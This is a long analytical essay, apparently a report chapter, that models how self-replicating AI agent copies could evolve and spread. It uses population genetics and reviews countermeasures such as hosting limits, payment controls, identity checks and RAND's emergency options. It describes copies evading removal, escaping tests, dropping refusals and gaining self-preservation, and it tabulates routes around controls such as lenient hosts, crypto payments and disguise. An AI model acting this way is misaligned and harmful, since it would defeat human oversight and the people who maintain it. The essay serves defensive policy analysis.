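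The formula 2s overestimates the survival chance of variants with large advantages. A variant that left twice as many successors as the others would have s = 1, for which the formula gives an impossible 200%. The true chance would be about 80% if the number of successors varied at random around two. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated the introduction of a single variant into a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The survival chance was close to 2s when s was small and fell below 2s as s increased. The formula also assumes a population of constant size. While copies are multiplying and hosts remove few of them, a new variant seldom disappears, and the wait is closer to 1/(Nu).

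Chance matters only while a variant is rare. According to *Investigating the Consequences of Interference between Multiple CD8+ T Cell Escape Mutations*, a study of early HIV infection, biologists treat a variant with advantage s as safe from chance loss once it has about 1/s copies. That is 100 copies for an advantage of 1% and about 14 for an advantage of 7%. Anyone who installs a change this useful on fifteen copies at once, or an agent that sends it to fifteen relatives, can avoid most of the risk of chance loss that a single mutant faces.

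When useful changes are common, several can arise at the same time in different lineages, which then compete. One copy may learn to find customers while another learns to avoid complaints, and if neither lineage can acquire the other's skill, one of the two will probably be lost. Sexual reproduction solves this problem in biology. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to merging, in which people combine two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. In his experiments, merged specialist models outperformed all their parents, as long as each parent's strongest contribution survived the merge. Training a child on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit, and merging failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions. A lineage that could merge with its rivals could gain their useful changes without waiting for the same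 changes to arise again in its own copies, but it would have to find the other copies and trust their files.

### Editing against selection

The takeover formula covers only the spread of a variant by copying. Owners and agents can also edit a trait into copies that lack it. The Price equation separates the two. Dividing the form given earlier by average fitness, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

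As before, z is a copy's value for some trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, Δz is the change in the trait from a copy to its successors, and a bar marks a population average.

The first term is selection, including selection by people, such as Ana's choice to duplicate the copy that advertised. The second term covers changes between parent and successor, including every deliberate edit. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions, so it can only divide a known change into these two parts. It can't predict what a population will do unless someone supplies the numbers.

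Suppose a trait lets a copy leave 10% more successors, and in each generation editing adds the trait to 1% of the successors of copies without it. The equation then gives the number of percentage points by which the trait's share rises in one generation.

| Share with the trait | Rise from selection | Rise from editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 2.38 | 0.48 |
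| 90% | 0.83 | 0.09 |

If μ is the editing rate, editing and selection contribute equally when the trait's share is μ/s, which is 10% in this case. Selection is weak at first because it acts on differences between copies, and there is little variation when only one copy in a thousand has the trait. At 30 days a generation, selection alone would take 49 generations, or about four years, to raise the share from 0.1% to 10%. Selection and editing together would take eight generations, or about eight months.

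While a trait is rare, which is most of the time it takes to spread through the population, a low rate of editing in a consistent direction changes its frequency more than a sizeable selective advantage does. Editing can also eliminate a trait that selection favors, just as a useful note disappears if too few successors keep it.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows the same effect with simulated songs. In each generation, 1,000 singers learned from five singers in the generation before. In one version, singers with complicated songs attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complexity. But the pupils forgot some of the difficult parts and filled the gaps with something more predictable, and after 20 generations the songs were much simpler. Similarly, if an agent condenses its memory before each copy, its notes could get shorter even if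 customers prefer the copies with the most detailed notes.

Successors can also change in ways that nobody intends. Gilestro trained successive generations of an image-generating network, each only on the previous one's output. Within fifteen generations, without any selection, the network went from producing thirty distinct kinds of image to producing one. Adding about 10% real data to each generation's training kept all thirty. In his mathematical model, the variety kept depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the training data, as long as they are a minority. Ten real examples per generation keep about 95% of the original variety.

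If a copy of Pilcrow adds 100 new jobs to its training texts before each successor, that is well above ten. Rare abilities need many more examples. If an item occurs once in 10,000 real examples, each generation needs about 10,000 of them for the item to have a good chance of appearing. If a request that Pilcrow ought to refuse comes once in 10,000 jobs, a lineage that retrained only on its own work could lose the habit of refusing even without selection against refusal. The loss would probably be slower than in Gilestro's network, because an adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

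For copies that people own, editing would almost certainly change the population more than selection would. The fine-tuned models that Laufer and colleagues traced changed quickly and in consistent directions, which is the kind of change the second term measures. Free-running copies have no owner to edit them, so the rate μ depends on how often agents rewrite themselves and whether their changes help.

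### Three ways to adapt

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao compared the speed of blind selection, inherited learning and deliberate search in their model, whose members choose between two actions. One action succeeds 40% of the time until conditions change permanently, after which it succeeds 60% of the time. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, while the rest still follow the old odds.

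Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed and the better-suited members multiply faster. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing 10% of the gap between their behaviour and the best one in each generation and passing on the result. Under agent-directed evolution, they first generate variants of their own behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant before the same learning step as in the Lamarckian case.

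Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations and measured how many generations passed before the growth lost to unsuitable behaviour fell to a given fraction of its initial level.

| Way of adapting | To 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

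If each generation lasted 30 days, reaching 1% would take about twelve years by selection alone, 22 months with inherited learning, and six months with search.

Darwinian selection is delayed mostly because suitable members are rare at the start. Their advantage is about 0.081 per generation, so by the takeover formula they need ln(10,000)/0.081, or about 114, generations just to become common. The learning lineage has no such delay because its members improve from the first generation.

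Lo and Zhao prove that learning has the faster long-run rate only if it closes more than a certain share of the gap in each generation. With these numbers that share is 7.8%, not far below their 10%. But the condition matters less when suitable members are rare. Even at 5% a generation, learning would shrink the gap to a tenth of its size and cut the lost growth to about 1% in 45 generations, far fewer than 145.

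The model's optimistic assumption that learning moves in the right direction matters even more here, because search relies on it too. In the model, an evaluator identifies the variant closest to the best behaviour. A free-running agent has only its income to judge by, which also depends on luck and the season. Selection works even if no one understands why a variant succeeds. The ranking therefore holds for agents that can tell fairly well which of their changes help, and the advantage of search would shrink as their judgement got worse.

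The model also measures time in generations, so it understates how fast an agent could learn. Pilcrow could revise its instructions every evening and make thirty changes before it could afford a successor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, a programming agent that changes its own tools while working on a task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

At least one study has measured a rate for directed search among agents, using a system that Müller and colleagues placed between breeding and an ecosystem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple programming agent that had tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 steps, the system chose a parent from an archive, gave a language model the record of a task the parent had failed, and asked for one improvement. The parent then made this change to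 its own code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the agents throughout, so only the scaffold changed.

The share of software problems solved on a test called SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included viewing files by line, replacing selected text instead of overwriting the whole file, making several attempts at a problem, and using another model to pick the best one. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, or about $275 for each new agent.

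Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. Each working agent had a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

in the draw for parents, where a is the share of problems it solved and n is the number of working offspring it already had. A childless agent that solved half the problems was about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless one that solved a fifth of them. Once it had nine working offspring, the two were about equally likely. People wrote this rule, and the agents couldn't change it. It deliberately holds back successful lineages to keep the others going, which natural selection wouldn't do. The archive also preserved agents that did badly. The line that led to the best agent twice passed through one that scored lower than its parent.

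Two comparisons suggest that the speed depended both on selection and on improved agents using their skills to improve others. When the system kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent, its SWE-bench score reached only 23%, so an intelligent editor making one sensible change after another gained almost nothing without selection among the results. When the original agent made all the changes, the score reached 39%. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues checked repeatability only on the cheaper Polyglot test, where three runs averaged 40.7% on a subset of the problems with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

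Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350, and roughly 41 of the 80 agents were tested on that many, so testing accounted for well over half the cost of the search. A copy of Pilcrow that saved $10 a day would need six years to pay for a whole search like this. A thousand copies that pooled their savings could pay for it in just over two days and then share the improved scaffold. Directed search therefore favours lineages that cooperate and whoever has money, which at present means companies.

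Later systems reached higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several, including one by Liu and colleagues that solved 78.3% of 60 SWE-bench problems using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model small enough to fit on one gaming graphics card when stored at four bits per number. That result shows how good an inexpensive agent can become, but we can't tell how fast it improved without a starting score. All these systems also had a test with known right answers. A copy trying to find more customers learns whether a change worked only when the customers come, and with 30 to 40 days between successors, comparing 80 variants would take a long time.

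### Hendrycks's minutes and years

Hendrycks claims that multiple AI generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. A million generations in 80 years would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every two and a half seconds. Pilcrow's file could be transferred in 42 minutes, but the copy couldn't earn enough in that time to pay its successor's rent. At one generation every 30 days, 80 years would contain fewer than 1,000 generations, and at one a day about 29,000.

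Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a generation. Hendrycks describes AIs that change their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Each edit can alter an agent's behaviour at once, but it affects the population only when the edited agent multiplies or others adopt the change. A program that tests variants of itself inside one machine can produce new generations in minutes, as digital organisms do, and a company with thousands of idle servers can start new copies almost as fast as it can send the files. His figures could hold in those settings, but free-running copies that pay their own costs multiply much more slowly.

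He also expects that AIs could change as much in a year as a species does in thousands of years, which is easier to defend. With daily doubling, a variant that grows 10% faster needs about 100 days to reach half the population, so three or four such changes could follow one another within a year if there were always enough machines to run the copies. Editing could make changes of that size even in a population that doubles only once a month. With slow copying and blind selection, however, the population would change little in a year unless some variant had a very large advantage.

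The same arithmetic applies to Boudry's objection that a drive for self-preservation would take thousands of generations to evolve. A thousand generations take 82 years if each lasts 30 days, but less than three years if each lasts a day. Whether his estimate is reassuring depends on how quickly the escaped copies reproduce, and on whether agents have to evolve such a drive or can write it into their instructions.

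### When a new base model arrives

Open-weight developers release new models much faster than most of these variants could spread. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months after Kimi K3. At that pace, a developer would release about 24 models in the eight years that a variant with a 10% advantage needs to take over a slow-growing population.

People can keep using an old model after a new one is released, so release dates give only an upper limit on how often new models replace old ones. In the November ranking by blind votes, Kimi K3 placed higher than its successor. In the records of Laufer and colleagues, the ten largest model families each grew along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, and then levelling off. A variant that takes over a population follows a similar curve, but these curves count the derived models people had uploaded and don't show how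 the older families' share of use changed.

A free-running copy has good reason to switch to a better base model, which could do more jobs for the same rent. Switching would discard whatever had evolved in its adapter, because an adapter only works with the base model it was trained on, but its instructions, notes, contacts and tools could all move to the new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence that improvements outside the model still help after such a change. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best scaffold they had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a larger set of problems, compared with 19% in the original scaffold.

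If copies switch models every few months, small advantages stored in the weights would rarely have time to spread, and selection would act mainly on the scaffold. Lineages would still depend on the companies that train the models for their general abilities and many of their habits, including any refusal of harmful requests. But each lineage would choose which model to adopt, and a copy that found a new model too cautious could keep the old one or look for an altered version on Hugging Face.

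## Whether people can counter selection by controlling what copies depend on

Nobody can take published weights back, so a copy can keep using an old model for as long as it has a machine to run on. People still control most of the other things it needs, and they have five main ways to use that control.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it does to copies | How a variant could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
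| Hosting | Cloud companies, people who rent out graphics cards | Ends them sooner, blocks successors | Hosts that don't check, several hosts at once |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Cuts their income | A helper's bank account, direct payment in cryptocurrency |
| Networks | Internet providers, domain registries | Cuts them off from customers and from each other | Changing addresses, direct links between copies |
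| Patching | Software makers, device owners | Leaves fewer machines to take over | New flaws, devices that nobody updates |
| Defensive software | Companies, households, governments | Ends them sooner | Disguise, switching the software off |

All five measures lower a copy's reproduction number, R. Which one works against a given copy depends on how that copy supports itself. Patching, which means fixing known flaws in software, has no effect on Pilcrow because Pilcrow rents its machines. A bank has little power over a copy that runs on a hijacked television box and pays no bills.

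### New arrivals

If R stays below 1, every lineage ends eventually. The population can last anyway, because people can go on releasing new copies. Suppose m new copies go feral in each generation. A population of N copies then becomes

N_next = R N + m

and stops changing when

N = m/(1 − R)

With 100 new copies a generation and an R of 0.9, the population settles at 1,000 copies. The table gives the settled population for other values of R, and the number of generations it would take to fall below one copy if the inflow stopped.

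| R | Lasting population at 100 arrivals a generation | Generations to disappear after arrivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 917 |

If a generation lasts 40 days, 66 generations take about seven years. Defenders can halve the population of 1,000 by halving arrivals or by lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8.

Arrivals can come from people who release agents on purpose, owners like Ana who stop paying attention, agents that escape from a test, and people who restart deleted copies from stored files.

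A low R limits how far copies evolve as well as how many there are. In a population that depends on arrivals, the average copy is R/(1 − R) generations away from the copy that a person released, which is nine generations at an R of 0.9 and one at 0.5. Most copies would still resemble what people had released, and a trait that needed hundreds of generations to build up would rarely get that many.

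### Populations that grow only when they are large

R may also depend on how many copies there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model AI systems that work together to break into computers and start more systems there. In each round of attempts, the population loses a fraction μ of its members to detection, spent budgets and expired accounts. The joint attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new members for each existing one, so

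average change per round = N (κ p(N) − μ)

If members work separately, the chance of success doesn't depend on N, and the population grows only if each member is skilled enough to succeed with a probability above μ/κ. If they share what they find, p rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, where looking one step further multiplies the work. They also assume that the work a group can do grows as a power of its size. With their constants gathered into one exponent γ, the probability is

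p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−γ)

where p₀ is the chance of success for a group of N₀.

Suppose ten copies succeed 10% of the time, γ is 0.05, κ is 1 and the population loses 20% of its members each round. A group of ten shrinks, but a group of more than about 105 grows, even though no single copy has become more skilled. Ecologists call this kind of size threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a lone goldfish.

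With these invented numbers, a population below the threshold of 105 copies has a net loss of at most 1.6 copies a round, so two arrivals a round would be enough to carry it past that point. If defenders removed 30% of the copies each round instead of 20%, the threshold would rise to about 1,500, and reaching it would take more than 20 arrivals a round.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. It assumes that the fraction lost stays constant, though a larger population is probably easier to notice, and that there are always more machines to take. It also assumes that copies cooperate, which unrelated lineages may not do. Even without exact numbers, a safety test on a few agents can't rule out growth in a large group, so they want developers to deploy larger and larger populations in controlled environments and measure how hacking skill rises with size. That would be expensive, and large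 tests are also risky, as OpenAI's July test with some 1,200 agents showed. The developer of an open-weight model could run such tests before release, but nobody controls the size of the population afterwards.

### How removal selects for resistance

Removing copies favors those that are better at avoiding removal. Suppose every 100 feral copies of Pilcrow start two successors a day, and one variant escapes half of the attempts to remove it, perhaps by moving to a new host whenever a complaint arrives.

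| Ordinary copies last | Their growth per day | The variant's growth per day | Selection advantage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | −0.5% | +0.75% | 1.25% |
| 20 days | −3% | −0.5% | 2.5% |

When hosts work twice as fast, the variant's advantage doubles and it takes over in half the time, but its own numbers now fall too. A rising share of resistant copies therefore doesn't mean control is failing. Control depends on whether the most resistant variant can still grow.

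In medicine and farming, selection has often overcome people's attempts at control. Farmers and health officials began using the insecticide DDT widely at the end of the Second World War, and by 1947 some European houseflies had become resistant. British doctors received the antibiotic methicillin around 1960 to treat staphylococcus bacteria that penicillin no longer killed, and a laboratory reported resistant staphylococci in 1961. Genome sequencing later traced that resistance to the 1940s, before the drug existed, so some of the bacteria already had the gene and did not need a new mutation.

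Defenders can partly counter selection among copies if hosts and payment companies act in the same week. If hosts clamp down this year and banks the next, copies can adapt to one at a time. Combining drugs had a similar effect on tuberculosis. In a British trial in the late 1940s, most of the patients who received only streptomycin soon carried resistant bacteria. In a second trial, doctors gave patients another drug alongside it, and resistance became much rarer because a bacterium then had to resist both drugs at once.

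A farming method for slowing insecticide resistance transfers less well to AI agents. Since 1996, American farmers who grow cotton that makes its own insecticide have had to plant ordinary cotton nearby. Susceptible insects survive there and mate with the few resistant ones, which dilutes the resistance. Copies of an agent don't mate, so lenient hosts would mostly give them places to run.

### The chance of evolutionary rescue

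Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population heading for extinction adapts fast enough to survive. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, study it after a sudden change in the environment. For AI copies, such a change could be hosts clamping down together.

Suppose there are N0 copies at the start, and the clampdown shrinks their number by a fraction r in each generation. Over the whole decline there will be N0 + N0(1 − r) + N0(1 − r)² + …, or N0/r copies. If each has a chance u of acquiring a change that makes it resistant, N0 u/r resistant copies appear. As with any new variant, each founds a lasting lineage with a probability of about 2s, where s is now the rate at which resistant copies grow under the clampdown. The chance that at least one succeeds is

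P ≈ 1 − exp(−2 N0 u s/r)

With 10,000 copies and s = 0.1, the chance of rescue is as follows.

| Population shrinks by | u = 1 in 100,000 | u = 1 in 10,000 | u = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a generation | 18% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% a generation | 4% | 33% | 98% |

Faster removal helps because it leaves fewer copies in which a resistant change could arise. The percentages depend on how copies reproduce. *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* counts only the changes that arise in offspring born after the decline begins, which lowers the 18% and 4% to about 16% and 2%. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* assumes that births and deaths happen at random times, and its formula gives about 8% and 1%. In all three calculations, faster removal makes rescue less likely.

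Population size and the rate of useful changes matter only through their product, as *Adapt or perish* (2020) found for microbes whose surroundings get worse gradually. Removing copies when there are 1,000 of them therefore works as well as removing them when there are 10,000 and resistant changes are ten times rarer.

The table probably understates the benefit of harsh removal, because it keeps s fixed. In the model of *Surviving environmental change*, resistant copies grow in number only if their advantage over ordinary copies exceeds the rate at which ordinary copies decline. If that advantage is 20 percentage points and ordinary copies decline by 10% a generation, resistant copies grow by 10% and the chance of rescue is 18%. The chance falls to 6% if ordinary copies decline by 15%, and it is close to zero if they decline by 20%.

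Resistant copies that exist before the clampdown, however, make the population more likely to survive it. In the same model, resistance slows growth in ordinary times, just as a backup with a second host would cost Pilcrow extra storage fees. In standard theory, the resistant share is about u divided by the fractional reduction in growth. If resistance reduces growth by 5% and u is 1 in 100,000, about two of the 10,000 copies are already resistant, and the chance that at least one founds a lasting lineage is about 33%. Removing ordinary copies faster does not reduce that chance unless it also removes resistant copies.

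A rescue could go unnoticed for a long time. Orr and Unckless describe the total size of a rescued population over time as a U-shaped curve. Suppose one of the 10,000 copies is resistant at the start, its lineage grows by 10% a generation, and the rest shrink by 10%. After 46 generations, only about 160 copies are left. Defenders could easily conclude that they had won and move on, but the population would be back to 10,000 by generation 97.

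#### Agents that adapt on purpose

The values of u in the left-hand column of the table suit random changes, but agents that search for improvements would have a higher u. A copy warned by its host, for example, can read the reason and rewrite its instructions the same day. If one copy in a thousand finds a working change in each generation, rescue becomes almost certain at either speed of removal.

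Several rescues would also happen at once. *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue* treats successful mutants as arising at random at an average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. In a population that shrinks by 10% a generation, a u of 1 in 1,000 gives an average of 20 separate resistant lineages. Defenders who worked out how one lineage was hiding would still have to find the others.

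Combining measures helps most in this case. If one copy in a thousand can get around the hosts, one in a thousand can get around the payment companies, and the two abilities are independent, then one in a million can do both. The chance of rescue at a 10% decline then drops from nearly 100% to 2%. Independence is a strong assumption, since a single move to a lenient country might defeat both measures, and a capable agent could plan for both.

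Agents can also adapt only to what they know. A deleted copy can't tell related copies what led to its removal unless it shared a log with them first. If a host closes accounts without giving a detailed reason, agents will less often make changes that help them avoid removal, but honest customers may not know why they lost their servers.

Arrivals and resistance are harder to counter together than separately. If people keep adding copies, a declining population never dies out, so resistant variants can keep arising. With 1,000 copies, s = 0.1 and u at 1 in 100,000, a lasting resistant lineage appears about once every 500 generations, or 55 years if each generation lasts 40 days. With u at 1 in 1,000, the wait is five generations, or less than seven months.

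### What happened with Conficker

Past efforts against computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, show how such campaigns go. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just announced and fixed. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009.

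A worm that chooses its targets at random wastes some attempts on patched machines, so its R is R₀, its value with no patching, multiplied by the share of machines still vulnerable. If a third are vulnerable, patching stops the worm only if R₀ is below 3. If R₀ were 10, nine machines in ten would need the patch. Conficker kept spreading rapidly even though a patch was available.

Its authors released a second version on 29 December that also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. Every day, infected machines looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses generated by a formula. The authors needed to register only one of these to reach the machines, so defenders had to block all 250. In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the bodies that run internet addresses formed a joint working group to block the addresses, and mostly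 succeeded. But in March the group made two small mistakes, which let the authors install a third version on some of the machines. This version generated 50,000 addresses a day and let infected machines update one another directly. In April a further version sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it.

People wrote each of these versions, so Conficker's adaptation did not come from random mutation. Four versions appeared in about five months, which shows how quickly designed changes can follow a countermeasure. Language models that write code could let a lineage adapt this way without its authors, if the models can work out what went wrong.

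The working group succeeded in cutting the worm off from the people who wrote it, and they abandoned it, but the worm stayed on people's computers. Data up to September 2014 showed nearly a million machines still infected. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to warn owners and help them clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Differences between countries had more to do with their general level of computer infrastructure and how much unlicensed software people used. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without instructions wasn't worth contacting customers about.

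Such neglect harmed others. Some of the same machines were also infected with GameoverZeus, a separate piece of criminal software, so a computer that nobody cleans can host later malware too.

The remaining Conficker infections were mostly harmless because they depended on orders that never came. An AI copy with its own scaffold needs no orders, so blocking its link to an owner would not stop it. But a household is more likely to notice Pilcrow's model than a worm, because the model is a far larger file and needs a good graphics card. Copies on rented machines are even easier to remove, because the hosting companies know where they are and can delete them in minutes without help from a million households.

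### Central control of replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the strictest proposal, central control of AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says would have to be "absolute and complete". In the abstract of their paper, they propose gating replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing the pressures that select among them.

Complete control would bring arrivals to zero and R below 1. It isn't possible for existing models, because open weights are already on many thousands of private disks, and for future models it would end free copying and fine-tuning. That would badly hurt the many developers who build on open models, nearly all of whom have no interest in feral agents. Complete control would also give great power to whoever ran the central authority.

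Incomplete control selects for variants that escape it, but the gaps are dangerous only if some variant can multiply through them. The campaign against smallpox succeeded without vaccinating everyone. In its later years, health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. They had two advantages that opponents of feral AI would lack: smallpox infected only people, so animals could not reintroduce it, and no strain evolved a way around the vaccine.

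A narrower rule, which Boudry also supports, would forbid people to release agents that copy themselves without supervision. It would restrict ordinary users little and could reduce arrivals. If it cut them from 100 a generation to 20, the lasting population at an R of 0.9 would fall from 1,000 to 200. The ban would also put almost no selection pressure on the copies, because it acts on people before any copy exists. It would not stop people who mean to do harm, and it might miss careless ones. Ana, for example, gave Pilcrow permission to add capacity when work piled up, and probably never thought of that as releasing a self-replicating agent.

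### Thresholds and lineage records

Rana and Singh try to catch such cases by asking what a whole agent can do, whatever its owner intended. They propose that regulators look for five properties:

- the agent can copy itself or start new instances;
- its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist in ways that successors can inherit;
- something produces variation, such as rewriting, merging or fine-tuning;
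- something selects, such as rewards, market success or evading removal;
- the agent can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

While Ana was looking after Pilcrow, it had the second, third and fifth of these, and customers' payments gave it a weak version of the fourth. Permission to rent servers added the first. An assessment would therefore have flagged this change to one setting, which a test of the model's abilities would have missed because the model had not changed.

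Rana and Singh would tie release to firm limits, including bans on unsupervised deployment and on renting cloud machines without a person's approval. They would also require signed variants whose signatures the developer can revoke, independent logs of risky actions, and tests of whether the agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Developers would keep records of each variant's ancestry, covering its instructions, memory, tools and adapters.

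These rules would reduce arrivals from developers who comply. They would lower R only if others used them, for instance if hosts refused to run agents without a valid signature. Someone who holds the weights can delete a signature but can't forge a valid one, so hosts would have to do the checking. Unsigned copies would then move to hosts that don't check, and selection would favour the copies best at finding such hosts.

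Records of ancestry might also help investigators trace a feral copy to a person and stop further releases, if they could match its adapter to a recorded ancestor. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, one group played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible was one of their main needs. The rules would mostly mean more paperwork for large companies. Rana and Singh aim them at "high-impact" systems, and a freelancer's proofreading agent probably would not qualify, so the rules could miss the most likely source of accidental releases.

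### Checking who rents the machines

Governments could require companies that rent out computers to identify their customers, as banks have had to do for decades. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was mainly meant to stop foreign hackers and military users, but such a check would also make it harder for a copy to rent a machine in its own name.

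Controlling what copies depend on lowers their copying rate. Pilcrow's quieter variant has an R of 1.2. If half of its attempts to open an account failed, R would fall to 0.6, and a population with 100 arrivals a generation would settle at 250. Few other measures seem likely to have such a large effect without acting on the models themselves.

Copies could respond by paying people to open accounts for them, using stolen documents or moving to hosts abroad. Moving abroad is the most likely response, but if the only host that does not check identities owns 500 suitable graphics cards, it can hold at most 500 copies the size of Pilcrow. Other companies can also refuse traffic from that host if it causes enough trouble. The rule would not affect copies on hijacked devices.

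The checks would fall on every customer, including journalists and dissidents with good reasons to rent a server anonymously. They would also burden people who rent out a single gaming card through a marketplace, which is the kind of machine Pilcrow needs. Some researchers propose tracking data-centre chips to keep advanced AI from hostile groups, but that would miss gaming cards and help only against copies of much larger models such as GLM-5.2.

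A lighter check might stop most neglected agents. Hosts could ask each customer to confirm every few months that a person still wants the server. Ana's copies would have stopped at the first unanswered request. But a language model can answer an email, so the confirmation would have to involve something a copy can't easily supply, such as a phone call or a bank's identity check.

### Emergency measures against a global outbreak

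If prevention failed badly enough, governments might want to act against all copies at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three ways the United States might do so alone and at short notice. It assumes an AI that threatens human survival or the continuity of government.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse would wreck power grids, and other nuclear states could mistake it for the start of a war. It would also be a poor way to counter selection, because copies in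 shielded buildings would survive and anyone with the weights saved on a disk could release new ones.

Governments could also try to shut down the internet. The United States could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of these companies are probably abroad. Disabling the 13 root servers behind the system that turns web addresses into numbers might be easier, because nine of their twelve operators have their headquarters in the US. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly. Governments could disrupt most traffic by cutting cables and the ten or twenty busiest exchange points, but the network has too many alternative routes to shut down completely.

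Vermeer points out that a shutdown would contain a rogue AI without removing it. It slows copying but leaves existing copies running. However, a copy that rents its machine would lose its customers and any way to pay, and would stop running within weeks, much sooner than a copy on hijacked devices. The shutdown would therefore work best against the copies that are easiest to remove by other means, while doing enormous harm to everyone who depends on the internet.

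The third option is to release other AI tools. One kind, which the study calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto machines and use up their computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. To keep up with the rogue AI, the vermin would have to modify themselves and spread to new systems. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch but regards it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. The switch could also fail through selection. If some of the vermin lost it through a faulty change, a shutdown order would remove all the others and leave behind another population of copies that the order couldn't stop.

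The other kind, hunter-killer AI, would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It might have a large advantage, since its owners could run it in data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. Vermeer doubts that hunter-killer AI could be independent enough to win and still stay under human control.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, though AI tools seem to have the best chance, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with each other in advance. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would be better wherever defenders can identify the targets. Local measures seem right for anything like Pilcrow, which would be a nuisance long before it threatened humanity. Measures as large as the three he studied make no sense against it.

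### Spreading defences or restricting open models

A less extreme approach than hunter-killer AI is to make computers and institutions so hard to attack that feral copies gain little. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before others exploit them, watch networks for intruding copies, and spot fraud. This lowers R for copies that depend on hijacking or stealing. Repairs are also hard to evolve around, because a copy has to find a different flaw rather than a better disguise.

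Some people see this as an alternative to restricting open models. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that open-source AI would no longer pose an existential risk if defences could stop even a superintelligent AI when it tries to do harm. Such defences would work regardless of who released the AI or why, whereas making one company's model safe does not make other groups' models safe. The Conficker worm shows one reason this is difficult. Defences have to reach machines that nobody maintains, and the owners bear little of the harm when the machines go unprotected.

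Restricting new open models can't reduce the number of existing copies, but it can keep future ones from getting better at finding flaws, earning money and rewriting themselves, which limits both R and u. The drawbacks are large. Hospitals and small firms that can't send their data to an outside company would lose good models that they could run themselves, including some that would have been used for defense.

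Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill, so defenders with access to the best closed models have that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that could exploit them. Delaying an open release is a compromise that lengthens this period but makes the developer less competitive for a few months. The period does little to protect devices that never receive updates, such as the cheap television boxes in Anthropic's tests. The only remedies for those are to replace them or to make manufacturers support them for longer.

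How far defence can replace restriction depends on how the copies get money and computing power. Defence could work well against copies that break into machines and moderately well against copies that commit fraud. But a firewall would not stop a copy that earns money by correcting product descriptions, pays for its server and starts a successor every 50 days, because it attacks nobody. Only its host or its payment company would have reason to ask who controls it.
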